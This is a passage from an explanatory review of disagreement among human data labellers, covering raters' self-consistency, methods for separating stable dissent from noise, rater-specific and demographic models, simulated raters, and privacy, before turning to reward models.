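agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p_i.

The gap therefore measures how far people differ from each other in a stable way.

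| Raters' chance of answering "offensive" | Agreement with themselves | Agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for half of them, 0% for the rest | 100% | 50% |
| 80% for half of them, 20% for the rest | 68% | 50% |
| 50% for everyone | 50% | 50% |

### Asking the same raters twice

Researchers seldom collect the data for this comparison. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched more than 80,000 language-processing papers for *Consistency is Key* and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. They then had US crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed everything.

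| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall agreement | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters contradicted themselves about 26% of the time, and two different raters disagreed 33% of the time, so on these items a second answer from the same person was almost as likely to differ as an answer from somebody else. The gap was widest for the sentence pairs, which researchers usually consider more objective than offensiveness. Every rater's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the result.

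The 26% is not a general rate, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed and studied only 16 people. For items like these, though, with two labels and 74.4% self-agreement, even a rater-specific model that knew every rater's usual answer could predict at most about 85% of their individual labels.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat answers would also reveal why people disagree. They expected raters to disagree with each other on subjective items while keeping their own answers, and to be inconsistent in their own answers as well on ambiguous items. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The two often disagreed (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), and the final categories had no significant relation to agreement either between or within raters. Repeat answers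 can show that a rater's label is unstable without showing the cause.

Labels that change between readings can still follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "contact" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between the readings was low for the functions (kappa from 0.17 to 0.29). But in two of the myths, the same function began one step earlier or later in another reading about twice as often as chance would predict. The example is useful even though it comes from a single reader, who also invented the scheme, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern.

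*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that raters who could choose several labels for a sentence pair chose only one in 83% of responses. It concludes that much of the variation lies between people rather than within them. However, a rater who seems certain of one label today may choose a different one next month.

### Estimating how much dissent is stable

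Developers don't need repeat answers from everyone to estimate how much of the disagreement is stable. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's primary label as the one that the rater would give most often if they judged an item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Suppose a rater departs from this label with probability f on each occasion. With two possible labels, two answers differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is

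r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2.

If a share s of raters chose a label on the recorded occasion, the share for whom it is the primary label is

s* = (s − f) / (1 − 2f).

Gordon and colleagues estimate r separately for groups of items that divided raters to a similar degree. They use repeated questions that many projects already include as attention checks. One dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments and about 100,000 repeat answers. On comments that 55 to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so f is about 0.18. For a comment with a 60-40 split, "toxic" is then the primary label of about 65% of raters. In every 100 labels for such comments, one would expect roughly:

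| Recorded label | Matches the rater's primary label | Departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" (60 labels) | 54 | 6 |
| "Not toxic" (40 labels) | 28 | 12 |

A minority judgement is therefore about three times as likely as a majority one to differ from the rater's usual answer, but around 70% of minority judgements still match it. Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, this calculation removes inconsistency without assuming that one side is right. For raters who effectively flip a coin, f is 0.5 and the formula divides zero by zero, as it should, because they have no primary label to recover.

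Gordon and colleagues used the method to evaluate classifiers, not to train them. In a conventional test on the toxic comments, a classifier that always gives the majority label would have a perfect AUROC of 1. It scored 0.70 against the raw judgements and 0.73 against the estimated primary labels. If the estimates are right, annotators' inconsistency with themselves explains only a small part of the drop, and stable disagreement between annotators explains most of it.

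However, the correction may be too small. Raters remember their answers if an attention check comes soon after the original question, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which self-agreement fell as the interval grew. Gordon and colleagues also tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which a rater had judged the same comment at least three times. The correction moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the value based on each rater's most common answer. They also acknowledge that some raters would accept either label, which a single primary label hides.

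### Asking raters to take back their mistakes

A changed answer doesn't show whether the rater now thinks the original was a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked raters about this directly when they revisited the labels they had explained for sentence pairs. The raters upheld 88.6% of their own explanations.

This is well above the 72.6% self-agreement that Abercrombie and colleagues found on sentence pairs from the same original collection. The two studies used different raters, and most of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' were trained students of computational linguistics. Reviewing an explanation is also easier than labelling again, because a rater can accept that an old explanation makes sense without choosing the same label. But raters read their colleagues' explanations before deciding, which may have persuaded some to abandon a defensible view.

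Removing the labels that nobody upheld reduced the average from 1.76 labels per item to 1.50, which means many sentence pairs still had two labels that somebody upheld. Labels chosen by fewer raters were more likely to be errors, but usually weren't. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of the four raters had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100.

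They also tested whether training confidence could be used to find errors. They scored each method by average precision, which is higher when a ranking places errors nearer the top. Low confidence alone scored 22.8, compared with 14.7 for a random order. Counting raters scored 40.8, and using confidence to break ties raised this to 50.4, the highest of any method they tried. A model's confidence is therefore a weak sign of a mistake, and it is most useful when combined with the raw judgements.

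### When a model is confident in the minority label

Anand and colleagues rely more heavily on confidence. They list minority judgements to which DisCo assigned a training confidence above 0.9 while the Single-GT model's confidence in the majority label was below 0.5. After reading these examples, they conclude that the majority labels appear inaccurate and the minority labels more suitable. Conversely, they take a minority judgement to be inaccurate when DisCo's confidence in it is below 0.1 and the Single-GT model's confidence in the majority label is above 0.5.

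Some of the examples are convincing, such as a short piece of homophobic abuse labelled "supportive". But that one comes from the hate-speech data, where the combined label was based on a score from ten questions, so the mistake may lie in the scoring and not in any vote. Other examples are debatable. Most raters did not find the tweet "Fragility at its finest" offensive, and the reverse rule treats the dissent as an error, although a reader could reasonably take the tweet as a taunt.

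Whichever label the rule favours, it leaves each text with one correct label, which is the assumption Multi-GT training is meant to avoid. A perspectivist, who regards differences between raters as information worth keeping, would keep both labels unless there was separate evidence of a mistake.

A model may predict a dissenter's label with high confidence for several reasons, so confidence alone is not enough evidence that the majority made a mistake. The text may resemble many others that nearly everyone labelled as the dissenter did, which would suggest a majority mistake. But if one rater answers "not offensive" 95% of the time, a rater-specific model will predict that answer with high confidence for almost any text. DisCo may also have memorised the label.

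Overruling the majority is reasonable when its own members would take their labels back. With small panels, this will happen by chance. Suppose "offensive" is every rater's primary label for a set of messages, and each rater departs from it 12% of the time, the average that Gordon and colleagues estimated for toxic comments. Panels of three would then produce a majority for "not offensive" on about 4% of the messages. Nearly all of those panels would have one dissenter, whose label matches the one all three raters usually give.

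A rater-specific model could help find such cases. A developer could leave a contested item out of training, then use the model to predict how each rater in the majority would label it. If the model predicts that they would agree with the dissenter, their recorded labels are out of character, and the developer should ask them again. If it predicts the labels that both sides gave, there is no reason to discard either side's labels.

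### Personal views and imposed rules

A rater who gives the same answer every time can still be wrong if the task was to apply a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which invite raters to give personal views, from prescriptive guidelines, which tell them to apply a stated rule. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive data, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive data.

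To show the difference, they split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

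The low figure for the short definition means that developers who want raters to apply a rule but give them only a sentence or two will mostly collect personal views. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets have this defect, so their labels are neither a proper survey of opinions nor a consistent application of one standard.

The meaning of a minority judgement depends on both the guidelines and the rater's consistency:

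| | Guidelines ask for a personal view | Guidelines impose a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rater repeats the label | A stable view, which the data should keep | A consistent misreading of the rule, or a gap in it |
| Rater changes the label | A slip, or no settled view | A slip, or a case that the rule leaves unclear |

Even when raters are given a rule, the majority can misread it, so Röttger and colleagues advise checking both the labels and the guidelines when raters disagree. High agreement shows that raters applied the same rule, but not that the rule is good. For example, the geographic guidelines that Aroyo and Welty criticised produced consistent answers.

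### Criticism from within

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) favour keeping raters' separate judgements but find several weaknesses in how researchers do it.

For quality control, projects have traditionally identified careless raters by how often they disagree with everyone else. A perspectivist project that did this would discard the opinions it was meant to collect, but without any filtering it would train on spam. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking raters against clear-cut items on which no reasonable person would disagree, or against their own earlier answers. These are good ways to deal with spam, but a strict consistency test would create a new bias, because it could exclude people who see merit in both readings and keep those with firm opinions. Abercrombie and colleagues' raters all had perfect approval records on the labelling platform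 and still changed a quarter of their answers.

Another criticism is that researchers look for perspectives mainly in demographic groups, although demographics explain only part of the disagreement. *Who and What?* (2026) supports this and attributes much of the variation to how individuals react to particular items. Fleisig and colleagues respond that hearing from people of different backgrounds is worthwhile even if they often agree. They recommend that projects also ask raters about experiences and opinions relevant to the task. For example, raters' social media use and their views on whether toxic content is a problem help predict how they label hate speech.

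The hardest criticism to answer is that perspectivists still have to decide which disagreements are acceptable, often without saying so. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which a rater could label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". For hate speech there is no such obvious limit. They propose stating the limits before labelling starts and giving reasons for discarding any data. This still involves a value judgement, but other people can dispute it. Asking raters the same question again can't replace this step, because a prejudiced rater may be perfectly consistent.

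Raters' answers can also depend on what they think the labels are for. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. If a project doesn't explain the purpose of its labels, raters may make different guesses about it, and what looks like a difference in values may come from different understandings of the task.

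### Preferences that form during the question

Developers also ask people to score or compare chatbot answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on these judgements and use its scores to train the chatbot. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people had no preference behind some of these judgements before they were asked. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on issues they had never considered, or formed them on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

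They looked for signs of this in two datasets with ratings out of 100, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

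In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 pairs (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, as when a rater gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They based the classification partly on content, assuming that a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so it isn't independent evidence that those raters had none.

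In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and found that the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater scored a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a differently worded version at 0. Three pairs are few, and their equivalence is a judgement, but a difference that large is hard to defend as a considered view.

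They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But part of the relationship may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whether or not those ratings are well considered. The changed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

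The best reply to their argument is that a preference can be real without being fixed. Economists' random utility models treat each choice as partly random, with the better-liked option winning more often. If someone picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time, two of their choices between the same answers will conflict 37.5% of the time, even though they clearly prefer A. Training on many such choices can recover that preference. People with no preference do limited harm if they choose at random, since their votes split evenly and only make other people's preferences harder to detect. The PRISM and PluriHarms evidence also consists of scores out of 100, which demand more precision than a choice between two answers. A rater who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might prefer it to a rude reply on both days.

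Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be defensible. They object that random utility models do not separate a weak preference from the absence of one, or from a response to wording or presentation order. Responses to wording or order are the most serious problem for training, because collecting more answers in the same format would not average them out. Developers can test for order effects by showing the same two answers in both orders. If 60% of raters choose A when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the majority for A in the first order is entirely an effect of position.

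## Whose judgements does the model learn well, and whose badly?

A rater-specific model can have a good average score and still predict some people badly. For a dissenting rater, who often disagrees with the rest, most of the training data comes from other raters and may be little help. Sparse raters, who labelled few items, give the model little to learn from.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested both concerns on 46 English datasets covering subjects such as hate speech, politeness and humour. They trained 15 algorithms from six families. One family was the multi-task design with a head per rater, in five versions. Two families came from recommender systems, which predict how a customer would rate a film. Another, MASDA, puts a small network for each rater between a shared encoder and a shared output layer. A fifth, TabFM, is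 a general-purpose model for tables that can predict a person's ratings from other people's ratings of the same texts. The simplest family predicts the average rating for the text, the rater or the whole dataset.

The researchers kept 5% of the labels out of training and had each algorithm predict them. They measured the error for each rater as the mean squared difference between prediction and label, divided by the squared range of the scale. When labels and predictions are both yes or no, this is the share of wrong predictions.

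They scored a rater's disagreement by taking, for each text the rater labelled, the share of its other raters who gave a different label, and averaging over texts. Sparsity was the share of texts that the rater had not labelled. They then fitted

error = a + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × test labels,

with the last three quantities in standard deviations and "test labels" standing for the logarithm of one plus the rater's number of held-out labels. The constant a differs for every combination of dataset and algorithm, so the regression compares raters only with others in the same dataset.

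| | Change in error per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

On a yes-or-no task, an increase of 0.025 means two or three more wrong predictions in every 100. The association with disagreement is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. The result held when the researchers left out each family of algorithms in turn, so it isn't explained by the simple averages, which one would expect to fail dissenting raters. The effect of sparsity was not statistically significant.

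The disagreement score is crude for long scales because it treats every difference alike. In seven of the datasets, which use scales of 0 to 100 or 0 to 200, ratings of 50 and 51 count as a full disagreement.

### Misrepresented or inconsistent?

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. But dissenting raters may also be harder to predict because they are less consistent, and the regression cannot separate the two explanations.

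Suppose two raters label 100 messages that everyone else considers inoffensive. One flags the 20 messages that contain a swearword. The other flags 20 at random. Both have a disagreement score of 0.2, and a model that predicts "not offensive" every time makes the same error on both:

| | Error of a model that predicts the consensus | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every message with a swearword | 0.20 | 0 |
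| Flags 20 messages at random | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Let p be the chance that a rater flags a given message and q the model's prediction. Then

expected squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures how badly the model represents the rater, and a better model can reduce it. The second term comes from the rater's inconsistency, which no model can reduce. The model's poor representation of the rater accounts for the whole error of 0.20 for the first rater, but only 0.04 of the error for the second.

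Separating the two terms requires repeat answers from the same people. Lowmanstone and colleagues may have removed some of the few repeat answers in their data, because when a dataset contained the same text more than once, they merged the copies and chose among conflicting labels at random.

Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, provide some evidence on what makes dissenting raters hard to predict. Their task has little to do with opinion. Raters read two consecutive sentences and chose the connective that fits between them, such as "because" or "whereas". There were 164 raters and about ten labels per pair of sentences. The researchers sorted the connectives into either five broad types of relation or 17 finer ones, then tried to predict each rater's choice. Their best model learned a vector for each rater and another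 for the rater's labelling habits. They divided the raters into three clusters by how closely their choices followed the majority's, and separately into two halves by number of labels:

| Raters | Accuracy, 5 types | Accuracy, 17 types |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreement with the majority | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Medium agreement | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| High agreement | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Fewer labels (93 on average) | 0.85 | 0.43 |
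| More labels (540 on average) | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Raters far from the majority had the worst results, and the gap was much wider with 17 types than with five.

Yung and colleagues then looked at four raters with unusual habits. One favoured comparisons and another favoured causes and conditions, and the model learned both preferences well. The other two often answered that there was no direct relation, and the model failed to predict when they would do so. The researchers read those cases and found that both raters tended to fall back on this answer when a pair was hard to interpret. This suggests that the model can learn a rater's unusual habit if the habit is regular.

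The researchers also examined 100 pairs that the same three people had labelled. About half of the labels that matched neither of the other two raters' labels reflected real ambiguity in the text, and about a sixth were errors the researchers could not justify. They did not report these proportions separately for raters far from the majority, so it is unclear how much of that group's poor result comes from such errors.

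Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset builders who want better predictions to write guidelines that increase agreement. Their regression compares people who worked under the same guidelines, so it does not show how stricter guidelines would affect predictions. Stricter guidelines would probably lower the error, but partly by leaving fewer differences between raters for the model to learn. That is an improvement if the raters were meant to apply a rule, but a loss if the project wanted their opinions.

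### Does a shortage of labels matter?

Mokhberian and colleagues checked whether rater-specific training treats people more equally. They compared the quarter of raters who matched the majority label least often with everyone else, and did the same for the quarter with the fewest labels. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the two groups, so lower is more equal:

| | Majority labels only | Multi-task heads | AART |
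|---|---|---|---|
| **Dissenting raters** | | | |
| Offensive tweets | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Irony | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| **Sparse raters** | | | |
| Offensive tweets | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Irony | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Both rater-specific methods reduced the gap for dissenting raters, greatly in the toxicity data but hardly at all in the irony data. For raters who labelled few texts, rater-specific heads made the gap much wider on the offensive tweets, while AART, which learns only a vector for each person, mostly avoided this. The irony raters all labelled similar numbers of texts, so that dataset provides little evidence about the effect of labelling few.

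A model that predicted everyone equally badly would have no gap in accuracy between raters, so a small gap is not always a good sign. If dissenting raters really are less consistent, even a perfect model would predict them less accurately, so zero is not always the right target either. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate unreliable raters from those who hold a different view, and that a coordinated group could use the extra attention to gain influence.

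They also added 16 artificial raters to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did. AART's vectors for the two groups were clearly separated, but the model may have separated them without learning what the contrarians object to. If most texts in a dataset have the same majority label, someone who always opposes it looks like a person with an unusually high or low threshold, which a single vector can capture.

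The results for heads seem to contradict those of Lowmanstone and colleagues, who found no effect of sparsity. Anand and colleagues also attributed DisCo's weak results on hate speech to a shortage of labels. Several differences between the studies could explain the apparent contradiction.

What counts as few labels differs between datasets. In Yung and colleagues' data, the less prolific half of the raters gave 93 labels each on average. That is more than the average rater of the offensive tweets (60) and over five times the average in Anand and colleagues' hate-speech data (17), so a shortage may do serious harm at 17 labels per rater but little at 93. Yung and colleagues conclude that all their raters supplied enough labels, which is plausible for five types of relation. With 17 types, accuracy was below 45% for both halves, so possibly neither half supplied enough.

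The choice of algorithm matters too. Lowmanstone and colleagues' estimate is an average over six families of algorithms, only one of which uses heads. Two of the three simple averages do not use the rater's identity, so more labels from one person cannot improve the predictions for that person in particular.

Their regression also makes an effect of sparsity hard to detect. A rater with 50 held-out labels has 50 times the influence of a rater with one. The regression also controls for the number of held-out labels, which is closely related to sparsity because both depend on how much a person labelled. This control is reasonable because Lowmanstone and colleagues split the data in a way that made sparse raters less likely to appear in the test set, but it may absorb part of the effect they were looking for.

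Moreover, the 20 datasets with the fewest labels per rater together carry only about 8% of the weight. The published totals imply that, after the researchers shrank the large datasets, raters gave an average of 1.7 labels each in ten of these datasets and 4.4 in the other ten. In eight other datasets, every rater labelled almost every text, so sparsity hardly varied.

The null result is therefore weak evidence that a handful of labels is enough to learn someone's views. When a rater has given few labels, a model can still predict their judgements well by assuming that they think like everybody else. That assumption is most likely to fail for raters who dissent, and none of these studies reports separate results for dissenting raters with few labels.

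### Can a demographic group stand in for a person?

Studies disagree about whether a model with little data on a person can predict that person's judgements using data on people of the same age, gender, race or education.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 US raters. They took a model with one head per rater and added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women's labels, for example, trained one shared layer. As a control, they built the same model with raters assigned to groups at random.

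| F1 on individual labels | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The real groups were no better than the random ones, and the same was true for age, education and sexual orientation. None of the differences was statistically significant. Men and women mostly labelled different comments, so the lower scores for women do not show that women are harder to predict.

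A weakness of this experiment is that every version had to train a separate head for each rater on an average of 22 labels. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that a model with so little data per person could not have used demographic information even if it were helpful.

A second study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, without separate heads. It used five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identity number, or both. When the test raters had also appeared in training, attributes improved the predictions somewhat and identity numbers improved them much more. Adding attributes to the identity number made no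 substantial difference. When the test raters were new, neither attributes nor identity numbers gave more than a negligible gain over the text alone.

Attributes helped the model predict the judgements of familiar raters but not new ones. To find out why, the researchers separated raters with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one, and found that attributes helped mainly with the unique profiles. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Asian women, older people or graduates.

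Several teams have reported better results when models are given raters' demographics. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reported that either demographic information or survey answers improved predictions of individual toxicity ratings by 10%. Adding rater identity numbers seemed to make the model worse, raising its average error from 0.77 to 0.80 rating points. Yet in jury learning, an earlier system tested on the same dataset, adding them lowered the error from 0.81 to 0.61. How much rater identity improves predictions depends on the model's design.

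*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) describes DiADEM, a model trained on two datasets, one of chatbot safety ratings (DICES) and one of political offence ratings. DiADEM learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute, and its loss penalises wrong predictions of how much an item's raters disagree. It substantially outperformed other neural models and prompted language models, and its predictions of disagreement on DICES correlated with the real disagreement at 0.75. Race and age received the most weight in both datasets.

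A correlation of 0.75 is high, but it measures how well the model recognises divisive items, and results on the Gab Hate Corpus suggested that a model can learn much of that from the votes alone. Large weights for race and age show that the model uses those attributes, but they may help it either to predict group opinions or to identify individual raters. Tests on new raters or with shuffled attributes can distinguish the two. In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, which included DICES among its five datasets, attributes barely helped with new raters.

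Zhang and Çöltekin report the largest gains. They used up to nine attributes per person, including politics and religion, with a contrastive loss like AART's on the raters' demographic vectors. But the size of the gain depends heavily on which model encodes the text:

| Text encoder | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with attributes | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
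| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The main results use Sentence-BERT, where attributes appear to add 31 points of F1 for hate speech. They add only about one point with the other two encoders, because the text-only model does far better with them. The text-only model was also trained on majority labels while the others were trained on individual labels, so some of the remaining gain may come from using individual labels. A text-only model trained on individual labels would have been a fairer comparison.

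The hate-speech test also had almost no new raters. At most one was missing from the training data, according to the published counts, so the model could again have used raters' attributes to identify them individually. The toxicity data is more informative because about a third of the test raters were new and the gain with BERT and RoBERTa was larger, at three to four points. However, Zhang and Çöltekin did not score the new raters separately.

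They also found that raters with nearby vectors had the same level of education more than twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that education shapes people's labels, because the model computes the vectors from raters' attributes, so two people with identical attributes get identical vectors however differently they label.

Other results are mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues) uses a rater's demographics to choose which parts of the model process a text, and reports especially strong results on datasets with much disagreement. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) found that combining attributes helped on four tasks in the 2025 competition, though a single attribute sometimes did better. The competition included no new raters. *When Does Demographic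 Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) describes the benefit as inconsistent, with attributes acting as noise in some settings.

On balance, demographics can improve predictions for raters in the training data, particularly those who gave few labels. There is much weaker evidence that they help a model predict the judgements of new raters. Most of the raters in these studies were American and judged general samples of text, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group membership to matter more when the texts are about the raters' own groups.

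### Can a language model play the missing raters?

Asking a language model to answer as a particular kind of person would be far cheaper than recruiting more raters. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this approach by having 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text is on a five-point scale. They compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that real groups had given the same text. They measured similarity with the Wasserstein distance, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the greatest possible mismatch.

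When given no demographic description, the models matched white and college-educated raters best. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, similarity was 0.089 higher for white raters than for Black raters. On a five-point scale, that gap equals moving more than a third of the probability by one step. In instruction-trained models, the gap was 0.047. The models matched men and women about equally well.

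Adding a description made little difference on average, but it moved predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes made the problem worse. The asymmetry appeared only in models with instruction training, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this training is a source of it. A developer who adds descriptions to represent minority raters could end up representing them less well than with no description.

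One example shows how a model given a description of a group can understate the disagreement within it. Four women rated a Reddit comment that criticised politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the top. Llama 70B, answering as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four ratings give a poor estimate of what women in general think, and groups were small throughout the study because each text had only about six ratings in total. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with two further measures that are less sensitive to small group sizes.

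Prompting a language model to predict individual raters' judgements works no better. In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, adding rater attributes to the prompts of a Llama 3 model that had not been fine-tuned had inconsistent effects, and fine-tuned models were more accurate on most tasks. In preliminary experiments by Lowmanstone and colleagues, asking language models to fill in missing ratings was expensive and did not improve on their other algorithms.

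Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, does not seem to solve the problem. Shetty and colleagues found that models prompted this way still failed to reproduce the structure of human disagreement. A plausible reason is that such reasoning helps a model settle on the best-supported answer, whereas the aim here is to reproduce a spread of answers. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra estimated raters' shares fairly well but was poor at finding contested comments, which suggests that the difficulty is not confined to small open models.

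More capable models may narrow these gaps. But a prompt containing only "a Black woman with a college degree" describes millions of people who disagree with one another, and even a more capable model can't recover information the prompt lacks. A few of the person's own labels would supply some of it. Developers also need to check simulated raters against real ones, so they can't tell whether a simulation is any good for a group with no real raters in the data.

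### People outside the pool

Every method so far learns from the people who did the labelling, and a model can be perfectly calibrated to them while misjudging everyone else. Suppose 90% of a minority find a certain phrase offensive, compared with 20% of the majority. The minority makes up 20% of the population, so 34% of the population would object. The share in the training data depends on who the raters are:

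| Minority's share of the raters | Raters who find the phrase offensive |
|---|---|
| 20%, as in the population | 34% |
| 5% | 23.5% |
| 0% | 20% |

If 5% of the raters belong to a minority group, a developer who knows the true proportions can correct the estimate by giving each of those raters more weight. But a few people's labels, including their mistakes, then stand for the whole group, and the correction assumes that members who take labelling jobs resemble those who don't. If none of the raters belong to the group, there is nothing to reweight, and the developer can't tell from soft labels or from a head for each rater that anybody is missing.

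Small groups often have too few raters to show how well a model learns their judgements. Only 23 of the 5,002 raters in the 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues identified as non-binary, and F1 for this group varied by six to seven points between runs, too much to tell whether any method predicted their labels well. Zhang and Çöltekin had 64 hate-speech test labels from non-binary raters and warn against drawing conclusions from them. Occhipinti and colleagues removed categories with too few raters, which left two genders, three races and nobody over 69. This was statistically sensible, but it means that their study of whose views a model reflects has no results for the smallest groups.

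Recruiting a few more people from each group helps only if they see relevant texts. Crowdsourcing platforms usually assign items at random, so a member of a small group may never label a message that attacks that group. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest giving all raters a shared set of disputed items. This would make groups directly comparable and let a rater-specific model learn how each person differs from the others on the same texts.

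### What a model of a rater gives away

Keeping raters' identities creates a record of what each person thinks. A list of posts that someone finds offensive can hint at their politics or their attitudes towards other races, as Sap and colleagues' correlations showed. A trained head or vector can reveal more, because anyone with access to it can estimate how that person would react to texts they have never seen.

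Replacing raters' names with numbers offers limited privacy. Orlikowski and colleagues' finding about unique profiles suggests that if a combination of age, race, gender and education singles out one rater for the model, it may also identify that rater to a colleague or employer who knows them. Leaving out demographics reduces this risk, and Lowmanstone and colleagues chose algorithms that don't use them partly because of such concerns. But a rater with unusual opinions may still be recognisable from their labels alone.

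Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who care about privacy can withhold labels without receiving much worse predictions. They note that their study cannot confirm this because it compared different people and did not remove anyone's data. But if a system predicts someone just as well from a few labels as from many, withholding labels does little to stop it from predicting them.

Removing a rater from a trained model is also difficult. A developer can delete the rater's own head or vector, but the shared encoder was also trained on their labels and would need retraining to remove their influence completely.

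For many purposes, a developer doesn't need to keep these records. If soft labels are enough, the developer can discard the raters' identities after counting the votes and checking the quality of the work, but can then no longer check whether the same people are outvoted each time. Raters with rare views or backgrounds would benefit most from that check, but they are also the easiest to identify if the records leak.

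## What changes when divided judgements train a reward model?

A classifier that returns 0.6 for "offensive" leaves its user to decide what to do about the 40% who disagree, but a chatbot has to write an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), two training stages separate the raters' judgements from that answer.

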